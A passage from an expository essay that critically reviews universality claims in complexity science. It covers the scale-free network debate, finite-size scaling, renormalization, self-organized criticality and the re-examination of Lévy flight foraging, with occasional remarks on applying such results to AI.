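Barabási replied to the preprint in March 2018, objecting mainly that Broido and Clauset had tested for something the theory doesn't predict. Real networks lose nodes, gain links between old nodes, and contain nodes that are inherently more attractive than others. By 2001, he wrote, theorists had shown that each of these effects bends the power law in a predictable way. He compared this to a falling feather, which doesn't follow the textbook law of acceleration but isn't evidence against gravity. He argued that researchers should first work out which curve the theory predicts for a particular network, then fit that curve.

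This is a reasonable way to study one network, but it is a weaker defence of a universality claim because it permits so many corrections. Barabási pointed out that 51 percent of the data sets in the preprint favoured a power law with an exponential cut-off, which growth models often predict, and he took this as support for the theory. But that curve can never fit worse than a pure power law, and its extra parameter lets it fit tails that preferential attachment did not produce. Physicists can calculate the drag on a feather from separate measurements. The equivalent for a network is to measure how it gains and loses links and then predict its degrees, which Barabási says researchers have done for several well-studied systems.

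His technical objection was that the criteria reject networks that are scale-free by construction. Broido and Clauset had generated 100 networks of 5,000 nodes by preferential attachment. None reached the Strongest grade, and only 62 percent reached the Weakest. Of the random Erdős–Rényi networks, 51 percent also reached the Weakest grade, although the two types are easy to tell apart because the scale-free networks have hubs with hundreds of links and no node in the random ones has more than about 20.

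The simulated network failed the Strongest grade because every new node made exactly three outgoing links, so the outgoing degrees could not follow a power law. That meant one of the three degree lists had to fail, and the Strongest grade requires 90 percent to pass. Barabási compared this to looking for the word "love" in "love" by checking what share of its fragments spell the whole word. Real citation networks have the same problem. The number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, but there is no reason to expect the length of its reference list to follow one.

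So the objection is correct about the 4 percent figure, which is a poor measure of how many networks have at least one scale-free list of degrees. But it weakens the general finding much less. In the simulation, 60 percent of the preferential-attachment networks reached the Strong grade, compared with 11 percent of real data sets. For the published version, Broido and Clauset also counted a data set if any one of its graphs met the criteria. Under that rule, directed networks built by preferential attachment reach the top grade, as they should, but only 18 percent of the real data sets do.

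The result for random networks is a problem for both sides. It occurs because the procedure can nearly always find part of a thin tail that looks like a very steep power law (the fitted exponents were all above 7.5). Passing the Weakest grade is therefore hardly evidence of hubs.

### Allowing a wider class of power laws

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, turned Barabási's complaint about pure power laws into a precise definition. They count a distribution as a power law if the probability of a degree above k is

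ℓ(k) · k^(−α)

where α is the tail index and ℓ is any function that varies slowly, meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for every fixed t as k grows. A constant qualifies, and so does a logarithm. Statisticians call these distributions regularly varying. The definition leaves the shape of the curve at ordinary degrees completely open and restricts only what happens in the limit.

Three standard estimators from the statistics of extremes estimate 1/α, and given enough independent data they can recover the exponent of any such distribution. Voitalov and colleagues called a list of degrees a power law if all three estimates were above 1/4, which corresponds to a density exponent below 5, and said that its second moment diverges if all three were above 1/2. They admit that the 1/4 cutoff is arbitrary.

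They applied this to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes each:

| Type of network | Number | Power law | Diverging second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 35 | 49% | 29% |
| Directed, both lists of degrees | 49 | 24% | 6% |
| Directed, at least one list | 49 | 82% | 45% |
| Two kinds of node, both lists | 31 | 35% | 13% |
| Two kinds of node, at least one list | 31 | 74% | 55% |

The rows for directed networks support Barabási's point about citation networks. Most of the 49 networks count as scale-free if only one list must qualify, but most do not if both must.

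The drawback of this broader definition, as Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge, is that no finite set of data can test it. One of their examples is a distribution that is flat except for a power-law tail containing one value in 5,000. A sample much smaller than 5,000 will probably miss the tail. Another is a growth model in which well-connected nodes attract new links at a rate slightly more than proportional to the number they already have. Its degrees do not follow a power law in the limit, but for one choice of settings the difference becomes noticeable only when the network has about 10^17 nodes.

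The method can also misclassify other heavy tails as power laws. The broad lognormal from the previous section has a local tail index below 4 at every degree that a network of realistic size would contain, so all three estimators would probably classify it as a power law. Voitalov and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are "definitely not" rare. Their results support only the weaker claim that networks with tails resembling a power law are not rare, and Broido and Clauset's lognormal networks might well have such tails.

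### Finite-size scaling

No node can have more links than there are other nodes, so even a perfect scale-free network must depart from the power law at some number of links. The power laws of magnets and fluids are also exact only in infinitely large samples, so physicists compare samples of different sizes, a test called finite-size scaling. If size alone causes the departures from the power law, they should change predictably with size.

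Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, adapted it to networks. For a network of N nodes, the hypothesis is that the share of nodes with a degree above k is

P(k, N) = k^(−γ) · f(k · N^d)

where γ is the tail index, d is negative, and f is one function that holds for every size. Multiplying P by k^γ and plotting the result against k · N^d should therefore put the curves for all sizes on top of one another.

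A researcher usually has a network at only one size, so Serafino and colleagues made smaller versions by keeping a random quarter, half or three quarters of the nodes, 100 times each. They then looked for the values of γ and d that made the curves for the different sizes match best. A score of about 1 for this match means that the curves differ by no more than their errors. They also required d to be the same whether they measured size in nodes or in links. They classed networks that met the tighter limits on both tests as strongly scale-free, and those that met looser limits as weakly scale-free.

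This method passes the check that Barabási had demanded. It rated 98 percent of 1,000 networks grown by preferential attachment as strongly scale-free and the other 2 percent as weakly so. It rejected all of the random networks. Of 185 real networks, 27 percent were strongly scale-free, 23 percent weakly and 50 percent not at all.

Half the networks failed, despite the paper's title. The fields that did well or badly were broadly the same ones Broido and Clauset had identified. The failure rate was 23 percent for computer networks, 30 percent for biological networks, 69 percent for social networks and 83 percent for infrastructure such as roads and flights. Serafino and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from the data, including the fungal networks, more than 100 snapshots of the internet and more than 100 graphs of Norwegian company boards, so their percentages are easier to interpret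 as describing different kinds of network.

The test has weaknesses of its own. A sufficiently broad lognormal distribution passes it. The samples differ in size by only a factor of four, but the scaling hypothesis concerns behavior over many orders of magnitude. Removing nodes at random also removes links from the remaining nodes, so a small sample isn't the same as the network at an earlier stage of its growth.

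A more recent experiment shows that the criteria can conflict even for a network whose origin is known. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-freeness under node removal*, grew networks of 100,000 nodes by preferential attachment and then deleted a fifth of the nodes, choosing hubs more often than others. The remaining degrees were still closer to a standard scale-free distribution than to that of a random network, so by that measure the network had stayed scale-free. But it failed the finite-size scaling test. Its score was 18, and the limit for even a weak pass is 3. When the deletions were random, the score was 1.25 and the network counted as scale-free by both measures.

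### How uncertain the exponents are

Even if a network's degrees follow a power law, the epidemic and failure results depend on whether its density exponent is above or below 3. In November 2026, Wang used 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection to show that common fitting methods often leave this unclear.

Degrees are whole numbers, so many nodes tie at the cutoff. This is a problem for one widely used version of the fit, which ranks the nodes by degree and keeps the top ones, because it can split a tie. Suppose that 18 nodes have more than 10 links and five have exactly 10. To estimate the tail index, the fit divides each kept node's degree by the cutoff, adds up the logarithms of the results, and divides the number of nodes kept by that sum. Say the sum is 10. If the fit keeps only the 18 nodes, the tail index is 1.8, which implies that the variance of the degrees is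 infinite. If it also keeps four of the tied nodes, the count rises to 22 but the sum stays the same, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The tail index is then 2.2, which implies a finite variance, even though the network and the cutoff are the same.

In 9.9 percent of the lists, the results from the two ends of the tie fell on opposite sides of the boundary. Some graphs supply several lists, and counting each graph equally lowers the figure to 8.2 percent. Wang also compared this method with Broido and Clauset's, which always keeps a tie whole. The two methods' results fell on opposite sides of the boundary in 10.6 percent of lists, partly because their cutoffs differed. The whole-tie method typically kept 3.7 times as many nodes.

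About nine lists in ten stayed on the same side in each comparison, so this doesn't overturn the earlier surveys. But two fits can agree and both be inaccurate. In simulated networks with four links per new node and a true tail index of 3, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 52 percent of the time at 10,000 nodes and 58 percent at a million. With smaller exponents, the interval was too wide. Wang derived a correction that works much better, but it requires knowing that the network grew by preferential attachment and how many links each node brought, which people are usually trying to find out.

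### Regularities other than the power law

Networks might share other patterns even if they don't share a degree distribution. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (Dutta, Ray and Clauset, March 2026) compared 254 social, biological, informational and technological networks, ranging from about ten to ten million nodes. It examined how four other properties vary with the number of nodes, n, and did not retest the tails of the degree distributions.

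The same types of curve fit all four fields, but the rates differed. The average number of steps between two nodes rises with the logarithm of network size, n. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.4 steps in biological networks and 0.6 in social ones. Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, falls roughly as n^(−0.5) in technological networks and n^(−0.3) in the other three fields. The mean degree rises slowly with size, although many models assume it stays constant. The tendency of well-connected nodes to link to each other hardly depends on size, and the data did not support the textbook view that this tendency is characteristic of social networks.

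Some of these trends are weak. Given the margins of error, the growth of mean degree in biological networks and of path length in technological networks could both be zero. Individual networks also vary widely around the curves, and mean degree can differ by a factor of nearly 100 among social networks of the same size.

It takes little to reproduce the shared curves, and this seems to be the most important point about them. Networks with links placed at random follow the same types of curve, although at the wrong rates. Rewiring the links at random while keeping each node's actual degree brings the rates much closer, and also keeping the division into communities improves the match further. A shared curve of this kind is therefore real and fairly general, but it reveals almost nothing about what the networks have in common beyond many nodes and a lot of randomness in their links.

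### What remains in dispute

Nobody in this debate still defends the claim that almost all networks follow a pure power law. Barabási says the theory never predicted it, and the methods of Voitalov et al. and Serafino et al. both classify many networks as not scale-free. The two sides also agree on some clear cases. Road networks fail nearly all the criteria for being scale-free, while maps of the internet do well on most of them.

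They also agree that degrees alone cannot show how a network formed. Broido and Clauset call the degree distribution a weak way to tell mechanisms apart, and Voitalov and colleagues consider identifying the mechanism from it impossible in principle, because different processes can produce the same distribution. Even a perfect power law would therefore not establish that a network grew by preferential attachment.

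For many purposes, the exact shape of the degree distribution matters less than how unequal the degrees are. Barabási suggests comparing the variance of a network's degrees with that of a random network of the same size. If it is much higher, the effects of hubs will appear whether or not the tail is a power law. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold when the real degrees are merely heavy-tailed. For example, if the degrees follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 and σ = 1.5, κ levels off at about 28 in a large network, so the epidemic threshold is about 0.035, one seventh of the random network's. The threshold never reaches zero, but a disease with an infection rate of 0.1 is above it and can spread anyway.

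Whether scale-free networks are "rare" is mostly a matter of definition. The share of networks that count as scale-free ranges from 4 percent to 82 percent, depending on whether the power law must be exact, whether the exponent must be below 3, and whether one list of degrees is enough. The right definition depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Arguing that faults will spread through a network of AI agents, however slowly they pass from one to the next, requires the strictest definition, in which the second moment keeps growing. A much weaker definition is enough to argue that a few agents will matter far more than the rest.

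Some of the apparent conflict over the data also comes from which networks each study included. Broido and Clauset put 63 percent of biological networks in the Not Scale Free category, while Serafino and colleagues rejected only 30 percent. But fungal networks make up about half of the biological data sets in Broido and Clauset's larger collection. By my arithmetic, excluding them would lower Broido and Clauset's figure to roughly 23 percent.

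The main open empirical question is whether the second moment grows with network size as the theory requires. Broido and Clauset saw little growth when they compared different networks, but large and small networks differ in many ways besides size. Serafino and colleagues found consistent scaling within many individual networks, but only by shrinking them artificially. Records of single networks as they grow would be better evidence than either. Voitalov and colleagues note that such records exist for some networks, but that nobody has yet worked out how to use them to test for a power law.

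## Deciding whether two systems share a mechanism

Different processes can produce the same power law, so an argument that applies a result from complexity science to AI needs separate evidence of a shared mechanism. Physicists can apply results from one material to another because they have a theory of which details matter.

### Why results carry over between materials

In 1895 Pierre Curie measured how the magnetization of nickel depends on temperature. His curves looked much like those for the density of carbon dioxide near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. In *Critical-point universality and fluids*, Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977) describe how physicists came to explain the resemblance.

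The Ising model, the simplest model of a magnet, is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The same grid can model a fluid if each spin represents a small cell of a container, with "up" meaning full and "down" meaning empty. The tendency to align then represents the attraction between molecules. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, call this a crude approximation of a real fluid, but it gives exact predictions for some behaviour of real fluids near the critical point.

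The renormalization group explains why such a crude model works. Near a critical point, patches of aligned spins grow far larger than the spacing between neighbours. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the spins into blocks L spins wide and replacing each block with a single spin that represents its average. This coarse-graining produces another magnet with slightly different parameters, in which every length is L times shorter. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson made this idea into a method of calculation by repeating the step many times. Once the parameters are close to the values where they stop changing, each step multiplies a parameter's remaining distance g from its final value by a fixed power of L:

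g′ = L^y · g

If y is negative, the parameter shrinks. With y = −1, ten rounds of grouping spins into blocks two spins wide shrink it about a thousandfold. Most of the differences between xenon and water shrink in this way. In simple fluids and magnets, only two parameters have a positive y and grow instead. One is the temperature, and the other is the magnetic field or its counterpart in a fluid. Exactly at the critical point, neither deviates from its critical value, so there is no deviation to grow. Everything else shrinks, and the description settles at a fixed point. All the materials in a universality class reach the same fixed point.

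The fixed point also determines the exponents. Let t be the fractional distance from the critical temperature and ξ the typical width of an aligned patch. Coarse-graining divides ξ by L and multiplies t by L^y, so

ξ(t) = L · ξ(L^y · t)

This holds for any L, so we can choose the L that makes L^y · t equal to 1. That gives ξ(t) = ξ(1) · t^(−1/y), a power law. Its exponent depends only on y, which is the same for every material in the class. Averaging over blocks can't change the number of dimensions, whether spins point along one axis or in any direction, or the fact that a force has a very long range, so those features determine which class a material belongs to.

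Experiments agree with this well. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the magnetization of a magnet shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, and so does the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour. Theory predicts that β is about 0.326 for three-dimensional materials whose spins have one axis. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements on simple fluids, 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. Only the first fully agrees with theory, but measurements on fluids, mixtures and magnets agree substantially overall. For a two-dimensional material with the same symmetry, theory predicts that β is 1/8, which *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) gives as an example of the theory's "incredibly strong predicting power".

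People who borrow the idea of universality tend to forget that the exponents apply only close to the critical point, and that the class doesn't determine where that point is. Carbon dioxide and water are in the same class, but carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C and water at 374°C. So even a proof that neural networks belong to a known universality class wouldn't by itself show how large a network must be before a transition occurs.

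### Power laws without a critical point

Many power laws need no critical point, and some need no interaction between the parts. Newman describes several ways to produce one, and the simplest combines two exponentials. Suppose that companies all start at size 1 and grow as exp(μt), and that their ages follow an exponential distribution with rate ν, as they will if new companies appear steadily and each has the same chance of closing every year. A company is larger than x only if it is older than ln(x)/μ, so

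P(size > x) = exp(−ν · ln(x)/μ) = x^(−ν/μ)

If the growth rate is 10 percent a year and the closure rate is 12 percent, the tail index is 1.2. Raising the growth rate to 15 percent lowers the index to 0.8, and the mean size becomes infinite. In a universality class, by contrast, small changes to the parts do not change the exponent. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) describes a more realistic version by William Reed, in which growth is random. The upper tail is still a power law, but the middle of the distribution is approximately lognormal.

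Multiplicative growth with a floor can also produce a power law. Suppose that each year a town doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, but can't fall below some minimum size. On a logarithmic scale, the town takes steps of equal length, more often down than up, and the floor stops it from shrinking indefinitely. In the long run, each size is half as common as the next size down, which gives a tail index of 1. If the chance of doubling were 1/5, each size would be a quarter as common as the next size down, and the tail index would be 2. Without the floor, the distribution of sizes would be approximately lognormal and would keep widening. *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* traces power laws in many fields to this kind of diffusion on a logarithmic scale.

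The first of these towns has an average growth factor of exactly 1 (2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3). Xavier Gabaix used a similar condition to explain why real city sizes have a tail index near 1. So an exponent can be the same in many countries for a good reason that has nothing to do with criticality.

Even random typing produces a power law in word frequencies. If a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability, each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Frequency therefore falls roughly as rank to the power −ln 27/ln 26, or −1.01, which is close to the exponent of −1 in Zipf's law.

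Random typing also produces Zipf's law, and many researchers took this as proof that the law reveals nothing about how languages work. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) disputes that conclusion, arguing that random typing is itself an optimal code because it gives the shortest strings to the most frequent words. The mathematical point seems right, but a monkey typing at random isn't trying to save effort. A pattern that matches the result of optimization therefore doesn't show that anything was optimizing, which matters when someone infers an AI system's goals from a curve.

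### The sandpile

A magnet shows critical behaviour only if someone sets the temperature precisely, which makes it puzzling that similar patterns seem common in nature. Self-organized criticality, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987, would explain this because it needs no tuning. Their sandpile model works as follows on a square grid:

1. Add one grain to a randomly chosen square.
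2. If any square holds more than three grains, it topples: it loses four grains and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear.
4. Keep toppling squares until none holds more than three grains. The whole sequence is one avalanche.
5. Only then add the next grain.

Strictly, the numbers represent the local slope of the pile rather than its height. On a three-by-three grid with three grains on every square, adding one grain to the centre causes ten topplings and sends 12 of the 28 grains over the edge. With two grains on every square, the same addition causes no topplings. A steep pile has large avalanches that reduce its slope, while a shallow pile has small ones and keeps filling up. This feedback holds a large pile near a particular average slope, where avalanches of all sizes occur.

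A sandpile is critical when a small disturbance can sometimes travel across the whole system. People often take "critical" to mean that every part is about to fail, but Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) point out in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* that this is true only of the one-dimensional sandpile, which is otherwise uninteresting. In two dimensions, squares hold an average of 2.125 grains, well below the level at which they topple.

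Watkins and colleagues propose three conditions that together should produce self-organized criticality. The parts must interact nonlinearly, usually through thresholds. Activity must come in distinct avalanches. The outside driving must be much slower than the avalanches, so that one ends before the next begins. Some physicists object that this last condition is a form of tuning, because someone has to wait for a sandpile to settle before adding a grain. The list may be incomplete, since a well-known model of forest fires was supposed to be self-organized critical but lacks the expected scaling.

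They also list three signs that a system is in this state: nontrivial power-law scaling limited only by the system's size, power-law correlations across space and time, and a critical point that the system reaches by itself. A power law in event sizes is only indirect evidence of these correlations, because some sandpile models in which grains move in one direction have power-law avalanche sizes but no spatial correlations.

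By these standards, the bursting financial bubble in Hendrycks's textbook is a doubtful example. Traders receive news and place orders throughout a crash, so the driving isn't obviously slow, and a single crash can't show how a market's disturbances scale.

Real sand didn't behave like the model in experiments in 1989 and 1990, which found no robust scaling. In 1996, Vidar Frette and colleagues found scaling in piles of long-grained rice but not in piles of rounder rice, so grain shape mattered even though the theory had seemed to make it irrelevant. Even the original computer model is a poor example, because researchers have never fully determined how it scales. A later model by Subhrangshu Manna shows all three signs much more clearly.

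The reputation of self-organized criticality grew much faster than the evidence for it. Scientific American's *Self-Organized Criticality* (1991) said that large interactive systems naturally evolve to a state where "a minor event can lead to a catastrophe", and suggested earthquakes, markets and ecosystems as examples. By 2015, Watkins and colleagues considered it long established that the concept doesn't explain all power laws, or even all fractals. They still defend the core claim that some systems tune themselves, but say that hard evidence comes mostly from computer models. They find it unclear why something that should occur under ordinary conditions is "so rarely seen". The concept has been more useful in plasma physics, where it helped researchers organize observations of solar flares and of bursts in fusion experiments.

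Self-organized criticality also does not imply that catastrophes are unpredictable, although Bak and Tang wrote that there was virtually no hope of making specific predictions about earthquakes. A large avalanche in a sandpile removes much of the slope that another would need, so the chance of another depends on past avalanches. Watkins and colleagues argue that such long correlations can make big events particularly predictable. Even if AI development does resemble a sandpile, it does not follow that AI disasters must arrive without warning.

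### A sandpile argument about food

Raymond's *Moloch and the Sandpile Catastrophe* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to the world food supply. "Moloch" is the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. Raymond argued that efficiency drives complex adaptive systems to become "supercritical". Cheap, reliable trade had led countries to depend on distant suppliers, and he saw a very strong possibility that the war in Ukraine would soon starve hundreds of millions of people.

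One commenter asked for a causal explanation based on how economies work, and noted that big interconnected systems can fail at many scales for other reasons. Raymond replied that investors see reserves as waste, so competition removes them. His example was carmakers that let their chip contracts lapse in 2020, when demand collapsed. When they tried to buy again in 2021, the chip factories had switched to more profitable products, and the carmakers had too little stock to keep producing.

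This is a plausible mechanism for fragility, and it fits part of the sandpile model. A factory that runs out of a component has crossed a threshold, and its stoppage can spread to its customers. The slow loss of reserves over decades could also count as slow driving. But a war between two major grain exporters is a huge external shock, whereas in a sandpile the grain that triggers the largest avalanche is no bigger than any other. The post gives no data on the sizes of past disruptions, so it can't show scaling or correlations.

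The self-tuning in Raymond's account is also incomplete. In a sandpile, large avalanches reduce the slope and keep the pile at the critical point. Raymond describes only the pressure towards fragility, and expects trade to become fragile again after every disaster. "Supercritical" means beyond the critical point, where even small disturbances would often spread through the whole system. That is hard to reconcile with the long stable periods he predicts. Another commenter pointed out that the European Union has spent enormous sums paying farmers to keep producing food regardless of foreign competition. If so, governments sometimes rebuild the reserves that competition removes.

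Others challenged the size of the shock. One estimated that losing three quarters of Russian and Ukrainian wheat exports would remove about 6 percent of world production, which happens once or twice a decade. Raymond answered that fertilizer shortages would raise the loss to at least 24 percent, because Russia supplied 40 percent of the phosphate. Two commenters found that Russia's share of world phosphate production was under 6 percent, and Raymond conceded that his figure applied only to exported fertilizer. With the lower share, his method gives a loss of about 10 percent. He also narrowed the risk of famine to places that depend on imported wheat, and no famine on the scale he feared followed.

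The argument about missing reserves in supply chains doesn't depend on the sandpile model, and neither does a similar argument about AI companies that cut safety margins to compete. The model would add something only if it predicted the sizes of the resulting failures, which would require the other conditions to hold.

### Stronger tests than a matching curve

Better evidence of a shared mechanism comes from checking several predictions at once. A theory of critical points ties the exponents of different quantities together. In fluids, for example, α describes how the heat capacity grows near the critical point, β how the density difference shrinks, and γ how the compressibility grows. They must satisfy

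α + 2β + γ = 2

One set of measurements gives α = 0.111 and β = 0.324. The third exponent should then be 1.241 ± 0.004. The theoretical value for this universality class is 1.237. This is a demanding test because heat, density and compressibility have to be measured separately.

For avalanches, a similar relation connects size and duration. Suppose that sizes have tail index a, durations have tail index b, and the typical size grows as duration to the power c. The events that last longer than T are then roughly those larger than T^c, so T^(−b) must equal T^(−ac), and c = b/a. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, size must grow as the square of duration. But this derivation uses only the fact that longer events are larger in a regular way, so the relation can hold without any critical point. An exponent relation is strong evidence only if rival explanations would be likely to violate it. (This became an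 issue in research on brain avalanches.)

Another test is data collapse, in which researchers rescale measurements from several systems and check whether they fall on one curve. Finite-size scaling applies the same idea to systems of different sizes. Levelt Sengers and colleagues show a collapse for xenon, carbon dioxide, water and two forms of helium. Each fluid has two constants of its own, but all five share the same two exponents and curve. Such a collapse is much less likely to occur by chance than five straight lines with similar slopes.

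Even so, the collapse gave physicists the wrong exponent. It required β = 0.35, which experiments on fluids had suggested since 1900, but theory predicted a lower value. The data covered temperatures within 5 percent of the critical point, where details that fade closer to that point still had some influence. Getting closer was difficult because a fluid near its critical point compresses under its own weight, so a probe one millimetre high averages over quite different densities. Optical experiments with a thermostat stable to 20 millionths of a degree later gave exponents near the predicted ones. A good collapse can therefore show that systems behave alike over the measured range but still give the wrong exponents for the limit.

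The most direct test is to change something and see whether the pattern responds as the mechanism predicts. The table gives the predictions for four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What sets the exponent | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth with random ages | The ratio of the closure rate to the growth rate | Faster growth makes the tail heavier |
| Multiplicative growth with a floor | The odds and sizes of gains and losses | Removing the floor turns the power law into a spreading lognormal |
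| Ordinary critical point | Dimension, symmetry and range of interaction | Moving the temperature away from the critical point cuts off the power law |
| Self-organized criticality | The universality class of the avalanches | After a disturbance the system returns to the critical state, but faster driving merges the avalanches |

Interventions also make models borrowed from physics useful in other fields. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena* (2017) examines a model that treats a crash as a phase transition among traders who imitate one another. It interprets the model as a causal explanation in the sense of the philosopher James Woodward, for whom, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. On this interpretation, the model should predict how weakening the imitation would affect crashes, and a regulator could in principle test that prediction. Researchers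 can't rerun wars or markets, but they can often rerun an AI system with one component changed, so they have less excuse for basing a claim about its mechanism on a curve alone.

### The dispute over minimal models

Philosophers disagree about why a model as unrealistic as the Ising model can explain anything about real materials. The usual answer is that the model and the material share the features that matter. Batterman and Rice (2014) reject this answer in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a minimal model explains because we can account for why a whole class of systems behaves alike and why the differences between those systems don't affect that behavior.

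Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of a fluid in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid. No real fluid looks like this, but after averaging, the model reproduces the way water flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. They use a renormalization argument to show that the model and real fluids belong to the same universality class. They argue that listing what the systems have in common (local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry) isn't enough. An explanation must also show why those features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant and why such different systems share the features.

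Lange's reply, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), makes three objections. First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid should equally explain the model, and no scientist reasons that way. Second, belonging to the same class is also a feature they have in common, so the account risks becoming the common-features account it rejects. Third, an explanation that appeals to a symmetry isn't defective just because it leaves the symmetry unexplained.

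*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one fluid. This answers the first objection, about asymmetry, fairly well, because the model itself doesn't provide the explanation. On the second objection, about the common feature, the paper replies that reaching the same fixed point is informative only because of the mathematics that shows which details don't matter. This objection looks partly verbal, since both sides accept that the systems share something and that the renormalization argument identifies it.

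*Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena* argues that the market model is a minimal model in Batterman and Rice's sense but explains crashes causally, whereas Batterman and Rice present minimal model explanations as distinct from causal ones. Physicists tend to care more about accuracy. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) holds that minimal models describe a transition with quantitative accuracy because they belong to its universality class. That justification doesn't apply to a model that nobody has shown to belong to the class.

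Lange's third objection is the part of the dispute that matters most for forecasting. He may well be right that a complete explanation of how water flows can leave its symmetries unexplained. But applying a result to a new system is a different task. The new system always differs from the old one in some details, and the forecast is only as good as the reasons for thinking those details don't matter. For fluids and magnets, the renormalization group provides those reasons. Anyone applying a result from sandpiles or markets to AI has to find them elsewhere, most likely in experiments on the AI system itself.

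## What re-examination did to four other universal laws

Researchers have re-examined several universality claims besides the one about scale-free networks. This section covers four of them: that foraging animals move in Lévy flights, that metabolic rate follows the 3/4 power of body mass, that larger cities produce disproportionately more, and that brain activity spreads in critical avalanches. They were chosen because people disputed them, so they illustrate where such a claim can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often universal laws fail in general.

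### Lévy flights in foraging animals

A Lévy flight is a random walk whose step lengths have a power-law tail with a density exponent between 1 and 3, so rare long steps connect clusters of short ones. In a Brownian walk, the usual alternative, very long steps almost never occur.

In 1992 five wandering albatrosses on Bird Island, South Georgia, carried loggers that recorded when their legs were wet. In *Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses*, Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues (1996) treated each unbroken run of dry hours as a flight between meals. They pooled 363 flights from 19 trips. On logarithmic axes, the distribution of durations fell on a straight line, implying a power law with a density exponent of about 2.

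In 1999 Viswanathan and others offered an explanation for that number, arguing that an exponent of 2 maximizes the rate at which a searcher finds sparse targets that it can revisit. With a lower exponent the searcher makes long straight trips away from food it has just found, and with a higher one it keeps covering the same ground. Natural selection might therefore have led many species to the same exponent. Researchers then reported Lévy flights in deer, bumblebees, grey seals, spider monkeys and fishing boats.

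A check of the raw data overturned the albatross result. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, found that the loggers had been running while the birds sat on their nests. One supposed 46-hour flight included 41 hours before the bird left the island. After correction, the longest flight fell from 99 hours to 20, and the points lay on a curve instead of the straight line a power law gives on a log-log plot. A newer set of 1,416 flights, timed to ten seconds, fitted a gamma distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially. Five of the six original authors, including Viswanathan, co-wrote the 2007 paper.

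Some of the other data did not measure movement between meals. The deer "flights" were times spent cropping and chewing at a single feeding site, and an exponential fitted these times better than a power law. Neither of the two bumblebee data sets convincingly supported the power law. In 2011 Edwards re-examined 17 data sets from seven studies and rejected the original power law for 16 of them.

In defence of the law, *Evidence for biological Lévy flights stands* (2008) had already fitted the new albatross data with a power law that has an exponential cut-off. It pointed out that such a curve looks straight only if the scaling covers at least a thousandfold range, which foraging data almost never do. This is a fair reason not to reject a law by eye, but it also means that the usual data can hardly confirm the law. The fitted exponent was also no longer the 2 that the theory favoured.

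Better tracking then revived the claim in a narrower form. Humphries, Weimerskirch and colleagues (2012), in *Foraging success of biological Lévy flights recorded in situ*, used GPS and sensors that detected when albatrosses ate. Individual birds showed both Lévy and Brownian movement. According to Science News' *Albatross forage with fractal-like flight*, the study covered 88 birds, which often used a truncated Lévy pattern over the deep ocean, where squid are scarce, and Brownian movement where food was plentiful. During Lévy movements, wandering albatrosses caught nearly four times their daily energy needs. Viswanathan said the finding overturned the 2007 study. The ecologist Simon Benhamou praised the statistics but thought a mixture of several ordinary random walks would describe the birds better.

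GPS created a new difficulty because its continuous tracks aren't divided into steps. In *A new approach for objective identification of turns and steps*, Humphries, Weimerskirch and Sims first tried ending a step wherever a bird turned by more than a set angle. A truncated power law fitted 4 of 27 birds with a threshold of 45 degrees, 17 with 90 degrees and 25 with 135 degrees, and they saw no clear biological reason to prefer any of these angles. They then followed movement along one axis at a time, ending a step when the bird reversed direction on that axis. With this method, a truncated power law fitted 20 of the 27 birds on both axes. However, merging steps and raising the lower cutoff removed about 69 percent of the data points, and the main comparison was only with an exponential distribution.

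Studying individuals matters because pooling can create a power law that no animal follows. Dipierro, Giacomin and Valdinoci (2025), in *The Lévy flight foraging hypothesis*, describe black bean aphids whose individual movements may be Brownian, although the population as a whole resembles a Lévy flight. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a share e^(−λl) of an animal's steps are longer than l, and the rate λ varies between animals with density b·e^(−bλ). If every animal contributes the same number of steps, the share of pooled steps longer than l is

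b / (b + l)

For large l, this is a power law with a tail index of 1, or a density exponent of 2. Differences between animals have therefore produced the same exponent that was supposed to be evidence of an optimal search.

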